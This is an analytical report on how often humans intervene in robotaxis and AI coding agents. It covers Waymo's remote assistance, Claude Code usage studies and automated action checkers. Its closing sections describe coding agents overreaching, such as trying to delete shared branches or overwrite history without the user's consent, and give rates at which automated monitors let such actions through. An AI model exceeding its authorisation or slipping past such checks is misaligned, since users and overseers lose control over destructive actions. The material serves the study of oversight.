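The same letter implies that some US and Chinese competitors do use remote driving. The remark comes from a rival, so it is weak evidence about any particular company. But it is a reason to be cautious when comparing staffing ratios between countries, because a person driving one car remotely can't help another at the same time.

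### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known figures on self-driving cars came from California's disengagement reports. Companies testing cars in the state had to report each year how many miles the software drove, how often someone had to switch it off, and why. People often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The score depended heavily on the safety drivers. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles, and each car needs five takeovers. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 40 times, including all five times it was needed. The second company's drivers take over only eight times and miss one of the five takeovers that were needed. The second company's score is five times better, though its testing is more dangerous.

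The reports also covered only testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a company with a permit for commercial deployment did not have to file them. The public record therefore became less complete just as the software became good enough to carry paying passengers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV argues that they gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they included precautionary and routine deactivations. Some of those who commented on the draft rules had also complained of the burden of reporting such events. Companies now report these instead:

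| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking | The vehicle brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more (testing permits only) |
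| Distance | All miles travelled |

The count of system failures reflects how often drivers need to intervene better than the old count did, because a nervous driver can't inflate it as easily. But it may be too narrow. If software that is running normally misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, the company might not report the takeover because nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

Remote advice is not on the list. A car that blocks a junction for four minutes, receives advice and drives away does not count as immobilised, because nobody had to retrieve it or drive it. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV also announced training and licensing standards for remote staff, but these don't show how often staff give advice.

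### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes how a request is handled from start to finish. When the car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a question, and it may do so even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system then finds an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question.

The software stays in control and keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent's answer, though the car may be standing still. Waymo reports that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests for help before an agent answers. Answers arrive within seconds on average, and the software can use or reject them. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. After answering, the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from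 any other car.

The choice of what to count as help could greatly change the result. Suppose Waymo's cars send agents 1,000 questions but settle 900 of them without help. Agents answer the other 100, confirming the car's plan in 80 cases and proposing something else in 20. The car accepts 18 of those proposals. One could reasonably say that people helped the cars 1,000, 100, 20 or 18 times.

Some requests for help concern the cabin rather than the driving, such as whether a passenger is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. A fleet that checks its seats more often would record more requests without driving any worse.

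Waymo's remote assistance has two tiers, and the senior one, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and dealings with the police. Its agents may intervene too late to prevent harm. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

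### What 70 agents could answer

Waymo doesn't publish how often its agents answer, but its February 2026 staffing, about 70 agents for 3,000 cars (43 cars each), sets a limit. Seventy agents on duty for all 168 hours of a week supply 11,760 agent-hours. Dividing the fleet's four million miles a week by that gives

4,000,000 / 11,760 ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent can give at most 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the cars drive. Waymo says the interaction typically lasts only seconds, and halving the assumed time would double the maximum number of answers per hour.

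| Time per answer | Most answers per agent-hour | Fewest miles per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 5.7 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 11.3 |

The calculation also assumes that all 70 agents answer questions without a pause, that any agent can answer any question, and that questions arrive evenly day and night. These assumptions are false because the 70 include the senior team, agents have different certificates, and taxis are busier at some hours. If agents spent only 70 per cent of their time on requests, the limit found in studies of supervisors' workload, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could answer at most one request every four miles.

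The figure of about one every three miles is therefore an upper limit on how often agents answer questions. The true rate could be one every 30 miles or one every 300, with agents idle for most of their shifts so that they can respond quickly. The cars could also send questions more often than once every three miles, since a car may resolve a question before any agent has spent time on it.

The only comparable company figure is old. In November 2023, Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, said its cars called on remote staff about once every four to five miles and were receiving help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 4.5 miles takes 18 minutes, and 3 per cent of that is about 32 seconds, so 30 seconds per answer is a reasonable assumption, at least for Cruise.

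Waymo's staffing doesn't by itself rule out a request rate as high as Cruise's in 2023, which was one every 4.5 miles. At that rate, each Waymo agent would have had about 76 requests an hour, and at 30 seconds each, these would have filled 63 per cent of the agent's time. Waymo says its rate per mile has fallen materially over time, which is a better reason to believe it is lower than Cruise's was, but the company hasn't published the figures.

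Cruise had already lost its permit to run cars without a driver when it made that disclosure. In October 2023 one of its cars stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. General Motors later closed the taxi service, so Cruise's figures come from software that no longer carries passengers.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. The blog post *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October, and *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November. The February figure of 70 agents is a poor guide to the autumn, because Waymo told the senator that it would adjust staffing as the request rate changed. If the number of agents had stayed at 70, there would have been 57 to 64 cars per agent.

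Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, and its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Because an empty car can also need advice, the rate of advice per ride would rise if cars drove further between passengers, even if they needed no more help per mile than before.

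### The number that seven companies withheld

Senator Markey asked each of the seven companies how often remote sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions a person's input changes what the vehicle plans to do. None of them provided either figure.

| Company | Reply on frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies, and the company is confident in its procedures |
| May Mobility | It changes constantly, isn't comparable between companies and is confidential |
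| Motional | No rate, but a breakdown of one type of request |
| Nuro | Details could compromise security, privacy or proprietary information |
| Tesla | Left the question out, and cited trade secrets for what it omitted |
| Waymo | A trade secret, and the raw number of requests is "not material" |
| Zoox | No figure, only that cars notify staff when they need more input |

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that the companies are hiding how autonomous their cars are. It argues that if remote staff often help the cars, the cars still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla lets its remote operators drive the cars.

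Waymo has a good argument against publishing the raw number of remote-assistance sessions. A car that requests unnecessary help out of caution would look less autonomous than one that never requests help and sometimes makes the wrong choice. But this doesn't justify withholding the share of sessions that change the car's plan, which would separate real help from routine confirmation. May Mobility is also right that companies count sessions differently. That is a reason to agree on a definition, which proposals for compulsory disclosure would have to supply.

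Commercial secrecy is a simpler reason for companies to withhold how often their vehicles request human help. Competitors could combine that rate with the size of a company's fleet to estimate its labour costs and track its engineering progress. The public also has an interest in this information, though a regulator could collect it without publishing it.

Motional's breakdown of its remote interactions does not show whether they have become less frequent. About 90 per cent concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Suppose that it had 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, the other kinds have risen to 94. Both fit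 the percentages, though the first is more likely if the software has improved as Motional describes.

According to its reply, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they become too busy, it can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or put fewer taxis on the road. By reducing the number of taxis, Zoox would be treating fan-out as a working limit on the size of its fleet. Withdrawing taxis when requests surge would also affect the records, because Zoox would log fewer requests on its worst days than it would have with those taxis still running.

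The senator's office also compared transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Delays matter most for Tesla, which gave no figure for them. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when a stationary car is waiting several seconds for someone to read a question.

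How a vehicle behaves when it gets no answer is probably more important. Aurora says its lorries would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars stay in a safe position if staff can't solve the problem remotely, and the company may send someone to the scene. Stopping safely protects the vehicle's occupants if an answer is late, but the stopped vehicle can still obstruct other road users.

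### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a junction where all drivers stop and take turns. They could also send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". A backlog built up, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

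Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was kept on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

The total work seems surprisingly small. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes. The trouble must have come from requests arriving together, from questions that took much longer than 30 seconds, or from having too few agents available. Waymo's account supports the first explanation but doesn't say how many agents were working. An average over the day would not have shown the problem.

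Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. This probably made some questions harder, because an agent may not be able to free one car until someone has moved the car in front of it. A system that gives each agent one car at a time from a shared pool isn't well suited to working out the order in which to move them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". This is persuasive about staffing, but the system was also designed to request confirmation, and Waymo chose to change that.

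Waymo said it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small. It has since begun giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The change should reduce requests even if the cars are no better at judging traffic. Whether it is safe depends on how often agents refused a crossing, a figure Waymo's account doesn't include. If agents approved 9,999 crossings in 10,000, the confirmations mostly caused delay, but if they stopped one in 100, the cars will now have to catch those cases themselves.

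According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments on waiting times, said the power cut showed that remote assistance needed to be regulated. Unlike the unnoticed drones in her experiments, the cars in San Francisco had signalled that they needed help, but their requests were held up in a queue.

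### A wrong answer about a school bus

Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, would have done better without the answer it got from a human. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The Waymo car, which was coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.

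Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The car had detected its own uncertainty, stopped and asked a clear question. The request was reasonable, but the human agent's response made the outcome worse. This would look like a success in a log that recorded only requests and response times. It also fits neither of the usual categories of error, a missed intervention or an unnecessary one, because the agent intervened when the car needed help.

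The senator's office argues that the case also weakens the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice, and this seems right. Software can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as Waymo's did with the cyclist. Checking advice is harder when the software requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene. It must then either follow the advice, including any mistake in it, or get little benefit from the request.

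The senator's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent's location makes the first less likely, since Waymo's agents with only foreign licences work in the Philippines. An outdated picture also seems doubtful. The bus had its lights on and stop arms out when the car stopped, and the arms were still out when the car left, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second should still have shown them. The agent may have misread the image, had a poor view or answered too quickly, but the preliminary account doesn't show which.

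Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses with a software update to 3,067 vehicles, and notified the US road safety regulator of the recall in December 2025. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The number of incidents that involved remote advice is not yet public, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

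Other failures may produce no request for help. Nusca reports that on 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, partly because several had driven into an active construction closure. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. If the cars didn't recognise the closure, they would not have requested help with it, so driving into it would not have raised the request rate.

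## Operating records from people supervising AI coding agents

The person supervising an AI coding agent is usually the one who assigned the work, and can follow each step on a screen. They can intervene at several points, and the intervention rate differs at each. The fullest public records come from Anthropic, which logs how people use its agent, Claude Code. As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often.

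### Five ways to step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a shop's customers reset their passwords online. The developer can supervise the job in five ways:

- Approve a plan. The agent lists the changes it intends to make, and the developer accepts or rejects the list before work starts.
- Approve single actions. The agent shows a permission prompt before it edits a file or runs a command, and waits for an answer.
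- Interrupt. The developer sees the agent changing the wrong file and stops it.
- Answer questions. The agent asks whether a reset link should expire after an hour or a day.
- Review finished work. The developer or a colleague reads the result before it joins the main body of code, usually in the form of a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes.

Approving plans and actions is management by consent. Interrupting is a loose form of management by exception, because the agent carries on unless somebody stops it. If a developer approves one plan, responds to 20 permission prompts, interrupts once, answers one question and does one review, that makes 24 interventions. Without the permission prompts, there would be four.

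### How long the agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers whole Claude Code sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company could not link these actions into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the transcripts. Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, so some results depend on its judgement of its own work.

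The study measures autonomy by the length of a turn. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

These longest turns are rare. Anthropic later reported that a typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 250 would include a turn this long. These turns probably reflect what the most ambitious users were doing. The median shows that most requests were small, and even an agent that can work for hours may need only 20 seconds to rename a file.

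Turn length depends on the supervisor as well as the machine, as neglect times did in Crandall and Cummings's robot experiment. A turn can be short because the agent got stuck, the user was impatient or the work was done. A faster model also shortens turns without needing more help.

Anthropic argues that greater ability cannot be the only reason the longest turns grew, because they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. It suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it harder work. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The agents had presumably not become less capable, so the fall is a good reason not to treat turn length as a measure of ability.

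### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

Both can rise because a user who stops approving each action has to correct the agent in some other way. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, and a new user and an experienced user both catch all ten errors. The new user catches five by refusing a permission prompt and five by interrupting. The experienced user, who sees few prompts, catches one by refusing and nine by interrupting. Interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, although the agent needs ten corrections in both cases. The experienced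 user also gives hundreds fewer approvals, so a count of all interventions, including approvals, would fall steeply.

This change of method probably doesn't account for the whole rise. If it did, users would have to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns in automatically approved sessions and only 1 per cent in the rest, which seems too large a difference. (Those rates give 5 per cent overall when a fifth of turns are automatically approved and 9 per cent when two fifths are.) Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when the agent needs them.

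The company also takes the rising interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible for the group as a whole, but two averages can't show that the people who approve everything are the same ones who keep watching. Some users might approve everything and stop watching while others interrupt constantly. The experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day.

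Records from other companies' agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

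### Fewer interventions by Anthropic's own staff

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Together, the two figures are better evidence than a count of interventions alone that the agent needed less help. If Anthropic's staff had simply become careless, the agent should have succeeded less often, but it succeeded more often. Few of the records from other industries include a similar measure of success.

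This evidence is still not proof. Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, and it might have missed the same faults the staff missed. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the count of interventions appears to cover all sessions. Employees of the company that makes the agent also probably learn to use it faster than its customers do.

### Who stops the work

As tasks became more complex, both Claude Code's requests for clarification and people's interruptions became more frequent, but the requests increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic gives the most common reasons why Claude Code asked and why people interrupted, based on a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

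| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
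| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with the agent's competence. Requests for access and approval, 23 per cent of the agent's stops, come mainly from limits on what it may do, and a more capable model would still need a password. The last three reasons account for 19 per cent of users' interruptions, and in those cases the user had finished with the agent or wanted something new. A team could therefore not expect to remove all interruptions by improving the model.

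The increase in questions suggests that the agent can to some extent recognize when it is uncertain. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before acting, may affect how often it asks.

### Prompts that people approve and plans that they reject

Although users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. Information theory puts a number on the difference. If people say no with probability p, each answer carries on average

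−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. That comes to 0.19 bits for a permission prompt and 0.96 for a plan, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no answer. One decision about a plan therefore reveals about as much of what the user wants as five decisions about single actions.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little of the agent's work, and one answer from the supervisor can redirect dozens of later actions. If each revised plan had the same 39 per cent chance of rejection, the agent would submit an average of about 1.6 plans to get one approved.

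People refuse few single actions, and most of those they do refuse are presumably harmless but unwanted rather than dangerous. The 1,053 paid testers in the experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. If everyday users refused dangerous commands at the same rate and refused nothing else, about 22 per cent of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce a refusal rate of 3 per cent, which is hard to believe. Users may often reject plans for similar reasons, such as wanting to add a detail or having thought of a better idea.

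Many users no longer see the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had in effect allowed everything. For example, a rule that permits any Python program also permits one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remain, and it would be higher if it included actions that users had approved in advance. Since August, Anthropic has been replacing most prompts with an automated check by default, so newer approval rates will not be comparable with these.

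Supervisors who approve an agent's plan still need to check some of its actions, because a plan leaves out details. "Delete old log files to free disk space" is a sensible plan, but the command that carries it out might name the wrong folder and delete the backups, and a person couldn't see that mistake by reading the plan. The best point to intervene depends on the error. People seem to be good at noticing that an agent is about to build the wrong thing, but bad at spotting one destructive command among many routine ones.

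If an agent asked about fewer actions, each prompt might be worth reading. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample from other companies' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before such actions would show a prompt about once in 125 actions. It would need to recognise them reliably, and the wrong folder in the last example shows why that is hard.

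### The same agent with different supervisors

People's knowledge affects how often they give an agent further instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, Claude listed the main decisions and judged whether the user or the agent had made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it).

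Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average. The figure was about eight when users made most of the execution decisions themselves and about 16 when they left most of the planning to the agent, so users who delegated planning sent about half as many messages per action.

Knowledge of the task made a similar difference. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program must follow counted as an expert, even without ever having written a program. A novice's message set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert's. Some of this gap reflects the kinds of work experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale came with about 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent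 more from bottom to top.

Experts gave fewer instructions per action and got better results. Only 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions run by users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the others. A novice who intervenes often may be struggling to explain what is wrong, so a high rate of intervention is poor evidence of careful supervision.

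Although interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, these figures suggest that they may have fallen per action. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, the rate would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the June study graded users' knowledge of the task, whereas the February study counted their sessions with the product.

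Both studies of Claude Code focus on interactive sessions. Non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity, according to the June study, which excludes it. In non-interactive sessions, people probably intervene much less, if at all, before the work is finished.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

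*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

METR's 27 hours are a person's working time, while the 45 minutes of Claude Code's longest turns are the agent's running time, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much of their ability people let agents use. If an agent needs half an hour for a job that would take a person 27 hours, a 30-minute turn already uses its full measured ability. The turn lengths are also ten months older, and they come from whatever work people brought, while METR chose its tasks to find the models' limits.

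Anthropic made the comparison itself in February, when METR put the horizon of its Claude Opus 4.5 model at nearly five hours. The company warned that the two measures are not directly comparable, but concluded that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Results from its own staff support this conclusion, since the staff intervened less and the agent did better.

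Part of the gap is sensible caution, though. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and few employers would leave a day's work unchecked at that failure rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in which a METR researcher revised a forecast upwards, describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A supervisor who couldn't tell in advance which attempts would succeed would have to check them all. The researcher also notes that agents have completed some very well-specified projects, such as a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. Clear instructions at the start can apparently replace much of the later help.

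Models' poor performance on tasks without a checkable answer is another reason for people to stay involved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the usage records fairly well. Users do most of the planning, where success is harder to define, and leave most of the execution to the agent. Tests can often show whether the resulting code works.

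### Google's steered and reviewed code

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure seems to contradict the rapid growth in AI ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) summarises its finding as some parts of AI research "getting automated, but humans remain involved".

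The headline figure of 88.1 per cent depends heavily on the definition of full autonomy. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI made 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes by September, but only 11.9 per cent of merge requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction. The headline figure covers the rest. If the 91.3 and 11.9 per cent figures cover the same changes, people made about 9 per cent of the changes themselves and gave the AI three or more rounds of instruction on another 79 per cent.

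A change that took two instructions therefore counts as autonomous, while one that took three short instructions falls into the same group as one an engineer rewrote by hand. If the average change once took ten rounds of instruction and now took three, people would be intervening 70 per cent less per change, yet the 88 per cent figure might hardly change. The measure also records the help engineers gave, some of which the agent may not have needed.

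| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length, Claude Code | Median 45 seconds, with one in 1,000 over 45 minutes | Time the agent runs before it stops |
| Time horizon, METR | Up to 27 hours | Time a person would need for a task the model completes half the time |
| Steered changes, Google DeepMind | 88% | Share of changes that took three or more rounds of instruction or that people made themselves |

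These figures cannot be combined arithmetically. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might need three instructions on almost every change because its users are particular about style, or none because its users only ask for small repairs. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. His claim can be true even if people steer nearly all of the work.

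The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75 per cent of new code across Google, up from 25 per cent in October 2024. Developers still intervene in every change by reviewing it after the AI writes it.

Reviewing the finished code can become the bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that AI-assisted programming was so fast that the delay in her team moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She had spent days on one feature, and the resulting pull request was enormous. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check instead of permission prompts complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. If each took 30 minutes to review, a team that used to complete 40 a week would need 25 hours of reviewing instead of 20, which would take up some of the time its developers saved on approving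 commands.

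## Operating records from automated reviewers and teams of AI agents

Some developers now put a second AI model between a coding agent and its user. The second model reviews risky actions and leaves only a few for a person to decide. In larger teams of agents, a lead agent assigns work to the others and answers their questions. In both arrangements, the human supervisor's workload depends on how much the reviewing model or lead agent refers to them.

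### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a logged incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would handle a job like this in several steps.

The agent might begin by reading project files, which fixed rules allow without a check because reading changes nothing. The rules also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. No rule allows the command that deletes shared branches, so it goes to the automated check. A fast first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a slower second pass reasons about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the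 check blocks the deletion.

The agent then receives the reason for the block and either looks for another approach, such as deleting only the local branches, or asks the user. If it finds another approach, the block doesn't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts the agent down if the session has no user.

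Three blocks in a row probably mean that the agent keeps trying the same kind of thing, whereas reaching the limit of 20 depends more on how long the agent runs. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, the chance that three given harmless actions in a row were all blocked would be about one in 16 million. But 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 mistaken blocks on average, so an agent that worked for days could reach that limit without doing anything wrong. As with the insulin pump's 90-minute limit, changing the threshold would change the number of handovers even if the machine stayed the same.

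### Blocks per action and interruptions per chat

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar check called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked.

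The 4 per cent figure is not the rate at which the agent interrupts people, because a chat can contain many checked actions and a block need not interrupt anyone. Cursor does not publish how many checked actions a chat contains, so the table shows what its two figures would imply for different numbers of actions if blocks and interruptions occurred at random.

| Checked actions per chat | Chats with at least one block | Share of blocks that interrupt the user |
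|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 89% |
| 10 | 34% | 18% |
| 20 | 56% | 9% |
| 50 | 87% | 4% |

The last column is the escalation fraction, the share of cases that this tier passes upward. Cursor's figures are consistent with a check whose blocks nearly always lead to a question to the user and with one whose blocks almost never do. Blocks probably cluster in a few risky chats, which makes the fraction even harder to infer. A chat with a dozen interruptions counts the same as a chat with one.

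The 40 per cent and 4 per cent figures aren't directly comparable either. The older figure covers actions at some large customers, which may have had unusually strict rules. The newer one excludes actions already handled by fixed rules or sandboxes (sealed-off environments where an agent can do little damage). If a tenth of all actions reached the check, it would block 0.4 per cent of the total.

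Anthropic reports that the check blocked the agent at least once in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company. Cursor's 7 per cent is the share of chats in which somebody had to respond, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Harmful actions that the check allows

A check interrupts people less often when it gets better at recognising harmless actions, but also when it becomes more lenient. Anthropic's tests of its check's two passes show how many more harmful actions can get through when fewer harmless ones are flagged.

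| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If agents attempt 10,000 harmless actions and 20 that overreach, the first pass alone would block 850 of the harmless actions and let through one that overreaches. Both passes together would block only 40 harmless actions but let through three or four that overreach. Users would soon notice that the agents were getting stuck less often, but they might not learn of the extra harmful actions until much later, if at all.

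The 17 per cent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. A more capable check might still make this mistake, because only the user knows what they meant.

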